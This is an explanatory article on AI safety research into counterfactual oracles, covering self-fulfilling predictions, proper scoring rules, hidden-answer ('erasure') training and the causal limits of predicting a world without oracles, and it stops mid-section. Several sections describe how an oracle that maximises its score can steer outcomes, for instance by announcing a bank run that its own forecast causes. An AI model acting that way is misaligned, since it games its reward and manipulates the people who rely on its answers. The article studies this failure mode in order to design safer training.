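# Training an AI oracle to predict a world without oracles

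## Why an oracle would be trained on a world that did not happen

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system whose only action is to answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, studied oracles as a way to use a machine more intelligent than any human without letting it act freely in the world. An oracle cannot move money or operate a laboratory, so it has fewer ways to do harm than a system that can. They warned that even this narrow design raises considerable problems. One is that people act on the oracle's answers, and their actions can change what the question was about.

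One proposed remedy is to have the oracle predict a world in which its answer has no influence. In the strongest version, that world has no oracles and no way to build one. This is an odd training task because training compares predictions with what happened, and that world never happens.

### The training loop and what it assumes

A predictor usually learns by making a prediction, after which its developers wait for the outcome, called the label, and measure how far off the prediction was. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its answer to the same question would be closer next time. If the oracle predicts that a company will earn 5 and the company earns 6, the squared error is 1, and the update raises similar predictions. Developers don't have to wait when the questions come from an archive, because the labels are already on file. When training continues during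 use, with each new label updating the model, it is called online learning.

Many questions call for a probability, so the developers need a way to score such forecasts. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best score on average by reporting their true expectation. The quadratic score, for instance, is twice the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. If the true chance of rain is 70%, a report of 70% scores 0.58 on average, a report of 90% scores 0.50 and a report of certain rain scores 0.40, so exaggeration lowers the average score. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the logarithmic score, which is also proper, is the usual training loss of large language models with its sign reversed.

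All of this assumes that the report does not affect the outcome, which is true for rain but not for many other subjects. The training loop does not check why a prediction matches its label. A forecast that came true because people acted on it produces the same small error, and the same update, as one that came true because it was well informed.

### When several predictions would all come true

*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a post by Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein that was online by January 2023, uses the stock market as its example. Suppose traders highly trust an oracle and ask it where prices are going. They buy if it predicts a rise, which raises prices, and sell if it predicts a fall, which lowers them. Each prediction is a fixed point, meaning that it comes true once it is published. Something other than the facts of the market before publication therefore has to settle which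 prediction is correct.

Accuracy scoring can determine which of several self-fulfilling predictions an oracle makes. Hudson and Treutlein describe a question with two such predictions, or fixed points. If the oracle reports an 80% chance of A, then A has an 80% chance, and if it reports 30%, then A has a 30% chance. Both reports are honest, but the expected quadratic score is 0.68 for the first and 0.58 for the second because the first leaves less uncertainty. An oracle that maximises its expected score would therefore report 80%, whether or not A is good for anyone. In the extreme case, the most predictable futures may be terrible.

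Oesterheld and colleagues work with a bank run. A newspaper publishes an AI system's estimate of the probability that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the estimate when they decide whether to withdraw their money. After a published estimate p, the probability of a run is p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). The formula has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Putting it through the quadratic score gives these values:

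| Published probability of a run | Probability after publication | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The calm fixed point and the disastrous one earn the same score, so the scoring rule gives the oracle no reason to spare the bank. The oracle earns its highest score by instead announcing that a run is certain, which slightly overstates the danger and causes most of it.

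Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which the honest report is the only best one), there are situations with a single fixed point where some other report scores higher. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to predictions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, except perhaps where it gives some outcome a probability of zero. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes each. On average, the best-scoring probabilities lay at a distance of 0.10 from the probabilities that held after publication. That error is far from negligible, but it is weak evidence about real markets because the simulation was a toy setting with linear reactions.

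A better scoring rule solves only part of the problem. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) showed in a model of yes-or-no predictions that proper scoring rules can reward an expert for manipulating the world. He also constructed a simple class of rules that avoids the problem in that model, which includes audits of the expert. Oesterheld and colleagues get a more general result for two outcomes: if the prediction's influence is bounded, some scoring rule brings the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point. No rule can do this with three or more outcomes. Even with two, the rule still favours either the highest or the lowest fixed point, so the oracle still has a reason to steer.

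Hudson and Treutlein themselves raise a reasonable objection to this argument. Historical records contain no cases in which the oracle's own prediction changed the outcome. On such records, a model that reports its estimates does as well as one that maximises its score, and it needs less computation, so training may well produce it. Such an oracle would have no preference for 80% over 30%. It would still have to give one of the two answers, and which one it gave would depend on some accident of training that nobody selected or examined.

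### A company whose earnings depend on the forecast

A toy model by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke illustrates the difficulty. A company earns an amount b, the baseline outcome, if nobody publishes a prediction of its earnings. If somebody publishes the prediction o, the company earns 0.7b + 0.6o, perhaps because a high forecast attracts customers and investors and a low one drives them off.

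Suppose the company would have earned b = 6 on its own. If an oracle works this out and publishes 6, the company will earn 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, and the forecast will look too low by 1.8. A published forecast o comes true only if o = 0.7b + 0.6o, which gives o = 1.75b, or 10.5. Unlike the bank run, this case has only one fixed point, but it is still far from b.

An oracle can end up at 10.5 without understanding its influence. Suppose that each quarter the developers train it on the latest result and publish its new prediction, with b unchanged. After publishing 6, it sees 7.8. It then publishes 7.8 and sees 8.88, publishes 8.88 and sees about 9.53, and continues to close 40% of the remaining distance to 10.5 at each step. Oesterheld and colleagues study repeated retraining in general and show that it converges to fixed points under suitable conditions. They count this in its favour because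 the final predictions are honest and the oracle doesn't choose them to maximise its score. But the process doesn't help somebody who wants to know b, because the error goes to zero without the earnings ever being 6.

### How people respond to being predicted

The coefficients 0.7 and 0.6 are invented, so they are not evidence that people change what they do because an AI system has made a prediction. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four preregistered tests of whether they do, with 1,305 participants. Three of the four used a game based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory, in which the participant takes either both of two boxes or only Box B. Box A always holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI system has predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted both. The contents are settled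 before the participant chooses, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only Box B.

In the first study, 41% of participants gave up the sure dollar when they believed an AI system had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when they believed a random wheel had filled the box. The gap was wider in the second study, with 601 people, where 45% and 42% gave up the dollar in the two AI conditions and 15.3% did in both random conditions. Participants had not seen the prediction when they chose, so believing that one existed was enough to affect their choices. In a third study, which used written scenarios such as a job interview, a human expert's prediction had a somewhat larger effect than an AI system's.

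The fourth study followed 201 people over five rounds. The supposed AI system predicted "only Box B" every time for about half of them and "both boxes" every time for the others. Participants learned each prediction only after they had chosen. The share of choices that matched the prediction rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last, although the predictions never changed and no prediction algorithm existed. Almost all of the rise came from the "both boxes" group, where only 30.6% still took Box B alone by the last round.

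Naito and Shirado read this pattern as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy. A financial motive could also explain at least part of it, because Box B was empty in every round for that group, so anyone who took it alone earned nothing and had a reason to switch. The study had no random control condition that could separate the two explanations. The distinction matters less for training an oracle than for psychology, since under either explanation the prediction helped produce the outcome that later made it look accurate. A developer who looked only at the match rate would have concluded that the system was improving.

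The first two studies also imply that if people act differently because they know a prediction exists, keeping its content secret does not fully recreate a world without a predictor.

### Changing the question

Hudson and Treutlein separate two properties of an oracle that are easy to confuse. One is which world it predicts. A factual oracle predicts the real world, including readers' reactions to its answer, and its correct answer for the company is 10.5. A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen in a stated world where its answer has no influence. If no forecast is published in that world, its correct answer is 6.

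The other property concerns how the oracle chooses its answer. An oracle is consequence-blind if it ignores every effect of its prediction when choosing it. A counterfactual oracle need not be consequence-blind. Hudson and Treutlein compare it to a person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight, who may pick an answer to impress their friends even though the question is about a fictional world. An oracle could likewise answer a question about a world without forecasts but skew its answer for the effect it would have in the real world. Conversely, a factual oracle may be consequence-blind if it has an accurate picture of the world and of the machine it runs on but does not recognize that it is that machine. Such an oracle might predict a copy of itself that predicts another copy, and so on, until it settles on a fixed point, with no objective determining which one. Hudson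 and Treutlein hold that a counterfactual target makes an oracle safer exactly to the extent that it makes the oracle consequence-blind.

Proper scoring depends on the probabilities being the same whatever the oracle reports. When an oracle predicts the actual world, its report affects the outcome, and there can be one fixed point (a report that is accurate once made), as with the company, or three, as with the bank. Training the oracle to predict a counterfactual world that its report cannot affect restores this independence. A strictly proper rule then has a single best report, the true probabilities in that world. But the description of that world must be definite enough to fix those probabilities, which is harder than it sounds when the description is "no oracle could exist".

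The drawback is that the answer is no longer a forecast. If the company publishes the counterfactual answer of 6, it earns 7.8. The oracle answered the question it was asked correctly, but the ordinary training loop would use 7.8 as the label and start moving its answers towards 10.5. Training the oracle to answer 6 requires labels from cases in which nobody published an answer.

In *Three Oracle designs* (2016), Stuart Armstrong presented a "Counterfactually Unread Agent", which answers as if nobody would ever read what it writes. He and O'Rorke later called this design the counterfactual oracle. Its labels come from occasions when the answer is deliberately left unread. Armstrong's *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019) added that the design needs no utility function and works with a plain sequence predictor, which brings it close to ordinary machine learning.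 A reader of his short post *An oracle standard trick* objected to the target because people who have come to rely on accurate predictions, and suddenly lose them, do not behave like people who never had any. Hudson and Treutlein considered a world in which the oracle does not exist, but its inhabitants would have every reason to build one, so they turned to a world where building one is impossible. They observed that nobody knows how to train for that target, because a developer can withhold answers at random but cannot have a random share of questions resolved in a world where oracles are impossible.

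## Which counterfactual worlds can supply labels

Hudson and Treutlein discuss four worlds for a counterfactual oracle to predict, in which its forecast has no influence on the outcome. If the oracle forecasts a company's earnings, the four worlds are ones where nobody reads the forecast, nobody built the oracle, nobody can build any oracle, or the public reads a different forecast instead. A developer can use a coin toss to bring about the first world, by hiding the forecast, or the last, by replacing it, and can then collect labels. A coin toss can't bring about the other two, because the oracle already exists.

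### Four ways to take away an answer's influence

The simplest counterfactual world to get labels from is one in which nobody sees the oracle's answer. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes choosing at random, for each question, whether people see the answer. When they don't, an automatic system records it and scores the oracle once the outcome is known. Hiding the answer leaves the rest of the world as it was. Other oracles still publish, people still know that this one exists, and a company that hired staff because of last year's forecast still employs them.

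An oracle that predicts the hidden-answer world is useful for warnings because it describes what happens if nobody hears them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want to make the prediction false by acting on it and avoiding the harm. A factual oracle has trouble giving such warnings, because a warning that works turns out to be a wrong prediction. Predicting the hidden-answer world still requires an outcome that somebody can check. Armstrong and O'Rorke note that answers about whether a medical treatment will work are informative only if somebody tests the treatment when the answer stays hidden.

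The oracle could instead predict a world in which it does not exist, but people there would have good reason to build a replacement. Hudson and Treutlein point out that when somebody wants to ask an oracle an important question, that is strong evidence that people would build another one. If the replacement also predicts a world without itself, it has to account for its own replacement, and so on. In the company example, an oracle that predicts no replacement forecasts the baseline of 6. Publishing 6 leads to earnings of 7.8, so an oracle that accounts for one replacement forecasts 7.8. The forecast is 8.88 with two replacements and nearly 10.5, the fixed point, with a long chain of them. Repeated retraining produced the same sequence of forecasts, but here the oracle arrives at them by reasoning, before anybody publishes one.

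Randomization is little help in getting labels from a world without oracles. A developer could toss a coin before starting work and build the oracle only on heads, but that gives one toss for one world, and tails leaves no oracle to train. Once the oracle exists, the developer can switch it off for randomly chosen weeks, but during those weeks its users will still remember it and its designers will still know how to build another. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) asks whether an oracle could ever be "singular and isolated", since building one is presumably evidence that more could exist.

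If no oracle can exist, the chain of replacements never starts. Hudson and Treutlein conclude that only a world where oracles do not and cannot exist rules out the fixed points that arise between counterfactual oracles. But to get even one label from that world, a developer would have to remove every oracle, including those of competitors and foreign governments, erase everyone's knowledge that oracles are possible, and undo whatever the oracles' past answers had changed.

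Hudson and Treutlein attribute many of these problems to users looking for something else to consult when the oracle is missing. They propose giving users a stand-in oracle, a simple predictor with preset outputs. The real oracle then predicts what would happen if the public read the stand-in's answer. If the stand-in always forecasts 5 for the company, earnings come to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.2. The right answer is 7.2 whatever the real oracle reports, so the oracle doesn't have to look for a fixed point. A stand-in that always forecasts 10 would make the right answer 10.2, so whoever chooses the stand-in can control, within limits, what the oracle will say. Hudson and Treutlein therefore warn against letting the oracle influence that choice.

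The developer can create the stand-in world by publishing the stand-in's forecast in place of the oracle's on randomly chosen questions. Readers must not be able to tell which of the two they are reading. If investors recognise a forecast as the output of a crude table, they will react to it less than they would to the oracle's, and the label will then come from a world in which the public does not believe the forecast it reads.

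| World to predict | Can a coin bring it about? | Right answer for the company | What its predictions are good for | Influence it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads this answer | Yes | 6 | Warnings, and baselines for questions with a checkable outcome | Other answers and other oracles, the knowledge that oracles exist, effects of past answers |
| This oracle does not exist | No, once it has been built | Between 6 and 10.5, depending on the replacements | Estimating what one oracle changes, if nobody replaces it | Replacements and other oracles |
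| No oracle can exist | No | Unknown | Questions whose answers do not depend on AI being possible | None from oracles, but markets and human forecasters remain |
| A stand-in oracle answers | Yes, if readers can't tell | 7.2, if the stand-in forecasts 5 | Questions about a world close to ours | The stand-in's answer, other oracles, effects of past answers |

The company's earnings in the no-oracle world are unknown even though this is a toy model with invented numbers. The model has a rule for quarters with a published forecast and a baseline for quarters without one. It has no rule for a world in which nobody ever expected a forecast, and data from the other worlds cannot supply one.

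### A condition that never occurs has no labels

To train an oracle to assume a condition C, the developer needs episodes in which C holds. For every kind of question x that the oracle will face, the probability of C given x must be greater than zero, a requirement that statisticians call positivity. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, make a similar assumption when they try to infer an AI system's future decisions from its past ones. Their assumption rules out a system that always does the same thing in the same situation, but they think it may be reasonable for a system that explores for a while before it settles.

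For hidden answers, the coin ensures positivity as long as it can hide any answer, including the ones people most want to read. If it hides one answer in a hundred, 10,000 questions will yield about 100 labels. But if the developers exempt questions about wars, the probability of hiding an answer about war is zero, and the oracle has no labels for wars, however many it collects on earnings and rainfall.

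In Armstrong and O'Rorke's reward formula, the oracle earns a score in hidden episodes and nothing in the others. An answer's expected reward is therefore the probability of C multiplied by the answer's expected score when C holds. If C never occurs, that probability is zero, so every answer has an expected reward of zero and training does not favour a forecast of 6 over a forecast of 600. The developer also cannot calculate the expected outcome given C from the records, because they contain no episodes in which C held and so no outcomes to average.

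The developer cannot work out the missing outcomes from data alone, even with many episodes in which C did not hold. Two possible worlds could behave identically whenever C fails and differently whenever C holds. Since C never occurs, both worlds produce the same records. Any estimation method, from a straight-line fit to an enormous neural network, gives the same answer for the same records. The right answers differ, so the method is wrong in at least one of the two worlds.

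### Two baselines behind the same published data

Suppose a developer does not know what determines the company's earnings, but publishes many forecasts and records the earnings that follow each one. A forecast of 5 leads to earnings of 7.2, 6 leads to 7.8, and 10 leads to 10.2. All the points lie exactly on the line 4.2 + 0.6o, where o is the published forecast.

At least two explanations fit. In the first, the company would earn 6 if nobody published a forecast. Publication multiplies this baseline by 0.7, perhaps because some customers dislike the attention, and then adds 0.6o. In the second, the baseline is 4.2 and publication only adds 0.6o. Since 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, both explanations give the same earnings after every possible forecast, so no amount of data from quarters with published forecasts can decide between them. They differ only for quarters in which nobody publishes.

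Publishing a forecast of zero is different from publishing no forecast, so setting o to zero, which gives 4.2, does not show what would happen without a forecast. If publication does scale the baseline, the company loses 30% of that baseline even when the forecast is zero. A developer who published random numbers could estimate the 0.6 reaction very reliably but would still learn nothing about what happens when no forecast is published.

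The two baselines are 1.8 apart, so every estimation method has an average error of at least 0.9 under at least one of the two explanations. The error could be even larger, because a baseline of 42 that publication scales by 0.1 fits the line just as well. Without an assumption about how strongly publication can affect the baseline, the possible error has no limit.

Adding more companies would not help the developer identify the baselines. Armstrong and O'Rorke's model has 26 companies, with baselines of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. Published data would give 26 parallel lines, which meet the vertical axis at 17.5, 16.8 and so on down to 0. The developer could read these values as the baselines themselves or divide each by 0.7 to get the baselines, and both readings would fit the data for all 26 companies. Only the company at zero has the same baseline under both readings, and even its baseline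 becomes ambiguous if publication also adds a constant amount to earnings.

One quarter with a hidden forecast would settle the question, because the company would then earn either 6 or 4.2. Real earnings vary for other reasons, so a real developer would need several such quarters. The coin is useful because it provides labels for the hidden-forecast condition, which published data cannot do.

The same difficulty arises again when the target is the no-oracle world. Suppose the company earns 6 in every hidden quarter. The existence of oracles may make no difference to it when no forecast appears, in which case it would also earn 6 in a world without oracles. Or investors may hold back in a hidden quarter because they are waiting for the forecast they usually get. In a world that had never had forecasts, they would not wait, and the company might earn 7. Both explanations fit every published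 and hidden quarter. Naito and Shirado's experiments are a reason to take the second one seriously, since their participants changed their choices merely because they believed a prediction existed.

### The world has no control group

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, describes a version of this problem using a model he credits to the statistician Donald Rubin. Every unit under study, such as a patient or a plot of land, has two potential responses, one if it receives a treatment and one if it does not. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference between them. For the company in a single quarter, the response is 6 if nobody publishes a forecast and 7.8 if somebody publishes a forecast of 6, so the effect of publication is 1.8. But the quarter happens only once, so nobody can observe both responses. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

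Holland describes two ways around this problem, both of which rest on untestable assumptions. The statistical one uses a large population of units. Researchers assign the treatment at random and compare the average responses of the treated and untreated units. Hidden episodes work this way, with questions as the units. They yield averages, which Holland warns may be irrelevant to the particular unit of interest if the effect varies a great deal between units.

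For the no-oracle counterfactual, the unit is the whole world. Imbens and Rubin, in a textbook chapter on the same model, allow a unit to be a classroom or a market at a particular point in time, so their definition does not rule out a unit this large. But there is only one world, and it already contains oracles, so there is no control group. A country that banned oracles would be an imperfect substitute, because its prices would follow foreign markets where traders use oracles, and its citizens would know that oracles exist. Comparing it with other countries would measure the effect of a ban in a world full of oracles.

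Holland's other solution, which he calls scientific, is to assume that the unit stays the same from one trial to the next. Someone who turns on a light infers that the room would otherwise have been dark, because it was dark a moment ago. This assumes that the room responds the same way whenever the trial takes place, which Holland calls temporal stability, and that the earlier trial has no lasting effect, which he calls causal transience. Anyone who uses the years before oracles as a substitute for a present without them relies on temporal stability, even though the economy has since changed for many other reasons. Transience is doubtful too. If a third of the 1.8 that the company gained from one published forecast carries over into the next quarter, and that quarter's forecast is hidden, the label will be 6.6 instead of 6.

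Holland also requires that each unit be "potentially exposable" to either condition, at least in principle. A student's schooling can be a cause in his sense because the student could have been schooled differently, but he denies that the student's race or gender can be one. It is hard to say whether the impossibility of oracles qualifies. A government could ban oracles, and a company could decide not to build one, but nobody has described an action that would make them impossible while leaving the rest of the world recognisable. Without such an action, it isn't clear that the effect of making oracles impossible is well defined, let alone measurable.

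A simulator can replay the same episode with one action changed. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, wanted to know what a car's camera would have filmed if the car had braked or accelerated at a moment when it did not. Real driving records don't contain this footage because each episode includes only one course of action, so the researchers replayed episodes with a different action in the driving simulator CARLA and used the result as the correct answer. Two existing video-prediction models did badly against it. In one case, the predicted video left out a red car that had come out of a side street and would have done so whatever the driver did. The video looked plausible, and without the replay there would have been no exact footage to compare it with.

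This method gave exact labels because the other road users followed a script. Zhang and colleagues limit their questions to about a second after the change, when other drivers have little time to react. But the oracle problem consists of other people's reactions, so a simulated economy would need rules for how investors respond to a forecast and how they behave where forecasts have never existed. Whoever wrote those rules would have to choose between the same explanations that the data left open.

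### What the causal hierarchy theorem adds

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general result that covers many kinds of causal questions. It sorts them into three layers, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Questions about seeing concern what usually goes together, such as high forecasts and high earnings. Questions about doing concern what would follow if somebody intervened, for instance by publishing a forecast of 10. Questions about imagining concern a case that has already turned out one way, such as what a company that earned 7.8 after a forecast would have earned without one.

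The causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost every causal model, data from one layer do not determine the answers at a higher one. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. No model is an exception when the two layers are observation and intervention, because for every model, some other model produces the same observations but different results under intervention.

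One of their examples concerns a treatment that half of all patients receive. Half of the patients recover, and recovery is equally common with and without the treatment. These records could come from a population in which the treatment does nothing, so giving it to everybody would leave the recovery rate at 50%. They could also come from a population in which a quarter of the patients would recover only with the treatment and never receive it, so treating everybody would raise the rate to 75%. In the second population, positivity fails because the patients who need the treatment have zero probability of receiving it, but the failure is hidden because the records include many treated and untreated patients.

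A hidden episode is an experiment. It produces data about the effects of an intervention, which is what is needed to predict what happens when nobody reads the answer, so the theorem is no obstacle to that prediction. The no-oracle world involves a different intervention, which nobody has carried out, and experiments with one intervention do not generally determine the results of another. Bellot and colleagues show this with an AI system that gives medical advice. The system has learned exactly what each of two treatments does to patients, but it must then advise patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a set value. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that both match all the earlier results but imply that different treatments are better for the new patients.

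Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference is still possible despite their theorem. Assumptions about how the world works can fill the gap that the data leave, and much of the research in their field is about which assumptions are enough. Weaker assumptions can at least narrow the range of possible answers. A developer could therefore write down a causal model of how forecasts affect earnings, remove the forecasts from the model, and compute what remains. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* moves the hidden answers into such a model, so that people can read every answer in reality. But an assumption then replaces the missing label, and the assumption can be wrong. A developer who assumes that publication doesn't affect the company's baseline will compute 4.2. If publication scales the baseline by 0.7, that answer is off by 1.8, and the developer cannot detect the mistake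 from any published result.

### Where oracles begin

Such a model also has to specify what to remove, and Hudson and Treutlein think an oracle is hard to define cleanly. Many existing systems make predictions, some of which are self-fulfilling. Hudson and Treutlein cite the flash crash of May 2010, in which automated trading helped drive American share prices down and back up within minutes. People can also make self-fulfilling predictions without machines, as in an asset bubble, where buyers who expect prices to rise push them up by buying.

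A world without any predictive machines would have no weather models or credit scores, and Hudson and Treutlein consider such a broad exclusion infeasible. The alternative is to exclude only machines above some level of ability. But ability is a matter of degree, and they expect any cut-off to exclude some machines needlessly while keeping others that the oracle's predictions could influence.

The correct answer depends on which forecasters the counterfactual world excludes. Suppose the 6 that the company earns without an oracle already includes the effect of a human analyst, who forecasts 5 every quarter. If her forecasts affect customers in the same way as the oracle's, they add 0.6 × 5 = 3 and multiply what the company would earn without either of them by 0.7. The company would therefore earn 6 in a world without AI forecasters, but (6 − 3) / 0.7, or about 4.3, in a world without forecasters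 of any kind. A scoring rule could reward either number. Until somebody decides whether the analyst counts, the question has no single correct answer, and the oracle might learn whichever interpretation is easiest.

### What a no-oracle world can tell us

Even a perfect prediction of the no-oracle world may not be very useful, because that world is so unlike ours. Hudson and Treutlein illustrate this with two requests. A world without AI systems might still produce useful research on alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend. But it would not produce good policies for delaying the deployment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people.

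The difference seems to be how much the answer depends on its surroundings. A proof that is valid in the other world is also valid in ours, and readers here can check it line by line. But a policy for delaying AGI has to work on particular companies and governments that have reasons to hurry. In a world where nobody can build AGI, nobody would need such a policy, and there would be no record of how well one had worked.

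Alignment research may be a worse example than it seems, because "no oracle can exist" describes two different worlds. In one, people know that they cannot build advanced AI systems, so few of them spend their careers on making such systems safe, and there is far less of the research that the oracle's users want to read. In the other, people don't know this, so they presumably keep trying and failing to build such systems, and the money they spend changes their economy. A question about the earnings of a company that makes chips for AI systems is an even worse example, since the company has nothing to sell in some versions of the no-oracle world.

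Developers need a counterfactual mainly for subjects such as share prices and elections, where people respond to forecasts. In those same subjects, a world without oracles could differ greatly from ours. Research is an exception, because whether an argument is right doesn't depend on how people respond to its publication.

The stand-in world avoids part of this difficulty. AI systems exist in it, so a policy for delaying AGI has something to delay, and the companies and governments that would have to accept the policy are the real ones. But the oracle's predictions about this world still depend on the stand-in's answers. If the stand-in always gives a 5% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years, the oracle will predict how a delay policy fares among governments that have just read that figure. A stand-in that always gives 60% could make the same policy look much easier to pass.

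## Training on answers that nobody reads

To get labels from a world where nobody reads the oracle's answer, a developer has to keep its answers to a few randomly chosen questions unread and train only on those questions. Each such question is a hidden episode, which Armstrong calls an erasure event and writes as E.

### One quarter, step by step

Suppose the company from the toy model would earn 6 without a published forecast, and the developer hides 1% of the oracle's answers. A quarter then goes like this:

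1. The developer asks what the company will earn, and specifies in advance which source will supply the final figure and on what date.
2. The oracle answers 5, and a computer stores the answer where no person or other program can read it.
3. Only now does a random number generator draw a whole number from 1 to 100.
4. If the number is 2 or higher, the computer publishes the answer and the episode ends for the oracle. The developer does not use this quarter for training, whatever the company goes on to earn.
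5. If the number is 1, the answer stays in storage and everybody waits for the end of the quarter.
6. The company reports earnings of 6. A program fetches the figure and scores the stored 5 against it.
7. The training algorithm updates the model on this label.

The wait in step 5 matters because what users do in the rare hidden episodes determines the oracle's answers in all the others. Armstrong (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, an early version of his paper with O'Rorke, warns users not to ask the question again straight away when an answer stays hidden. If a user asked again the next morning and published the second answer, the company would react to it. The label would then come from a world with a forecast in it, and training would move the oracle back towards 10.5.

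The scoring has to be automatic because anyone who looked at the stored answer while judging the outcome would be a reader. Armstrong allows that a person could supply the outcome, but only with great discipline and without knowing the prediction. Some entrants in his later contest for good questions to ask an oracle missed this requirement, and he reminded them that every question needs an automated way to check the answer.

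If the developer also trained on the published quarters, their labels would outweigh the hidden ones, because there are 99 published quarters for every hidden one. The oracle's answer would settle where it equals the average label, which is about 10.4 for this company, instead of 6. Even if the developer hid half of all answers, the oracle's answer would settle at about 7.3.

Armstrong's reward formula gives the oracle zero for a published answer, and a developer should implement this as no update. If the score is the negative squared error, zero is the best possible score, so an algorithm that treated the zeros as feedback would receive 99 perfect scores for every real one. The zeros would not favour any particular answer, because the oracle gets them whatever it says, but they would make the useful signal much harder to find.

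### Why the best answer is the unread outcome

Let F be the outcome, o the oracle's answer and S a proper scoring rule. Let I_E be 1 if the episode is hidden and 0 if it is not. The oracle's reward is I_E S(F, o), and its expected value is

P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E],

where the second factor is the average score in hidden episodes. The random draw does not depend on the answer, so P(E) is 0.01 whatever the oracle says. Multiplying every answer's score by 0.01 does not change which answer scores best, so only the second factor matters.

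With squared error, that factor splits into two parts:

E[−(F − o)² | E] = −Var(F | E) − (E(F | E) − o)².

The first part is the unavoidable spread of outcomes when nobody reads the answer. The second part is zero if the oracle answers E(F | E), the average outcome in hidden episodes, and negative otherwise. Suppose the company is equally likely to earn 5 or 7 when nobody reads the forecast. An answer of 6 scores −1 on average, and an answer of 7 scores −2.

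This argument holds only if the outcome is independent of the answer, and hiding the answer makes it so. The company cannot react to a number in a sealed file, so E(F | E, o) equals E(F | E) for every o. If the answer were published, the average outcome would instead be 4.2 + 0.6o.

Squared error is not the only suitable score. Armstrong gives a whole family of proper scoring rules, one for each smooth, strictly convex curve g:

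S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o).

The score is the height, at the outcome F, of the straight line that touches the curve g at the oracle's answer o. The average score over outcomes is the height of that line at the average outcome. A line that touches a convex curve never rises above it, so the line that is highest at the average outcome is the one that touches the curve there. The oracle therefore scores best by reporting the average. The curve g(o) = o² gives squared error, apart from a term F² that a hidden answer can't affect.

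The same formula works for questions that ask the oracle to pick something. Suppose the oracle has to name the most profitable of several companies and give the probability that it is right. With g(o) = o², if the oracle reports the true probability, naming a company with a 50% chance scores 0.25 on average, while naming one with a 30% chance scores 0.09. The oracle does best by naming the most likely company and giving its true probability.

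A published answer earns no reward whatever it contains, so an oracle that maximises this reward has no reason to tailor its answer to influence readers or to avoid a bad effect on them. If publishing a forecast of 6 would start a panic, the label in quarters when the answer is hidden is still 6, so training will teach the oracle to predict 6.

### Twenty-six companies and a small network

Armstrong and O'Rorke tried the procedure on their 26 companies, whose baselines run from 25 down to 0. The oracle was a small neural network with a single layer of 128 units between input and output. In each episode the network forecast the profit of a randomly chosen company, and it learned only from episodes in which its forecast stayed hidden. Its error in hidden episodes fell close to zero. Its error in published episodes also fell, but only to a minimum well above zero.

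That minimum can be calculated from the model's rules. An oracle that has learned a company's baseline b publishes b, and the company then earns 1.3b, so the squared error is (0.3b)², or 0.09b². The average of b² over the 26 companies is 212.5, so if the oracle is asked about each equally often, the average squared error of its published answers should settle near 0.09 × 212.5, or 19.1.

The same calculation works for other answers. For simplicity, suppose that the oracle's answers are always the same multiple of the true baselines:

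| Oracle's answer for each company | Average squared error when hidden | Average squared error when published |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 212.5 | 104.1 |
| Half the baseline | 53.1 | 53.1 |
| The baseline | 0 | 19.1 |
| 1.75 times the baseline | 119.5 | 0 |

Publishing an answer pulls the outcome part of the way towards it, even if the answer is bad, so an untrained oracle has a lower error in published episodes than in hidden ones. Armstrong's plot of the experiment shows the same pattern, with the published error starting below the hidden error and ending above it. The paper's text does not state the minimum, so 19.1 is an inference from the rules, not a result that Armstrong and O'Rorke reported.

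In the early version of the paper, Armstrong used slightly different companies. Their average profits ranged from −2 to 23, and each profit varied randomly around its average with a standard deviation of 1. In that version, even a perfect oracle would have an average squared error of 1 in the hidden episodes and about 15.5 in the published episodes.

A developer who judged the oracle by its public record would choose the last row of the table, where every published forecast comes true but every forecast of what would happen if nobody read it is 75% too high. The experiment shows that a simple network avoids this error if it trains on episodes in which nobody reads the forecast. But the test was easy, because the network had to learn only 26 numbers, the labels were clean by construction, each company appeared repeatedly, and published forecasts had no effect on later quarters.

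### Why the draw comes after the answer

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes the design in ordinary machine learning terms, most of which appear in the title. The learning is supervised, meaning that the model learns from correct answers, or labels, that somebody supplies. It has to be online so that the oracle can adjust as the world changes, although Dai warns that the oracle may perform very badly while it is still adjusting. The oracle's answer must not influence the label, but people may read the question and even use it to produce the label.

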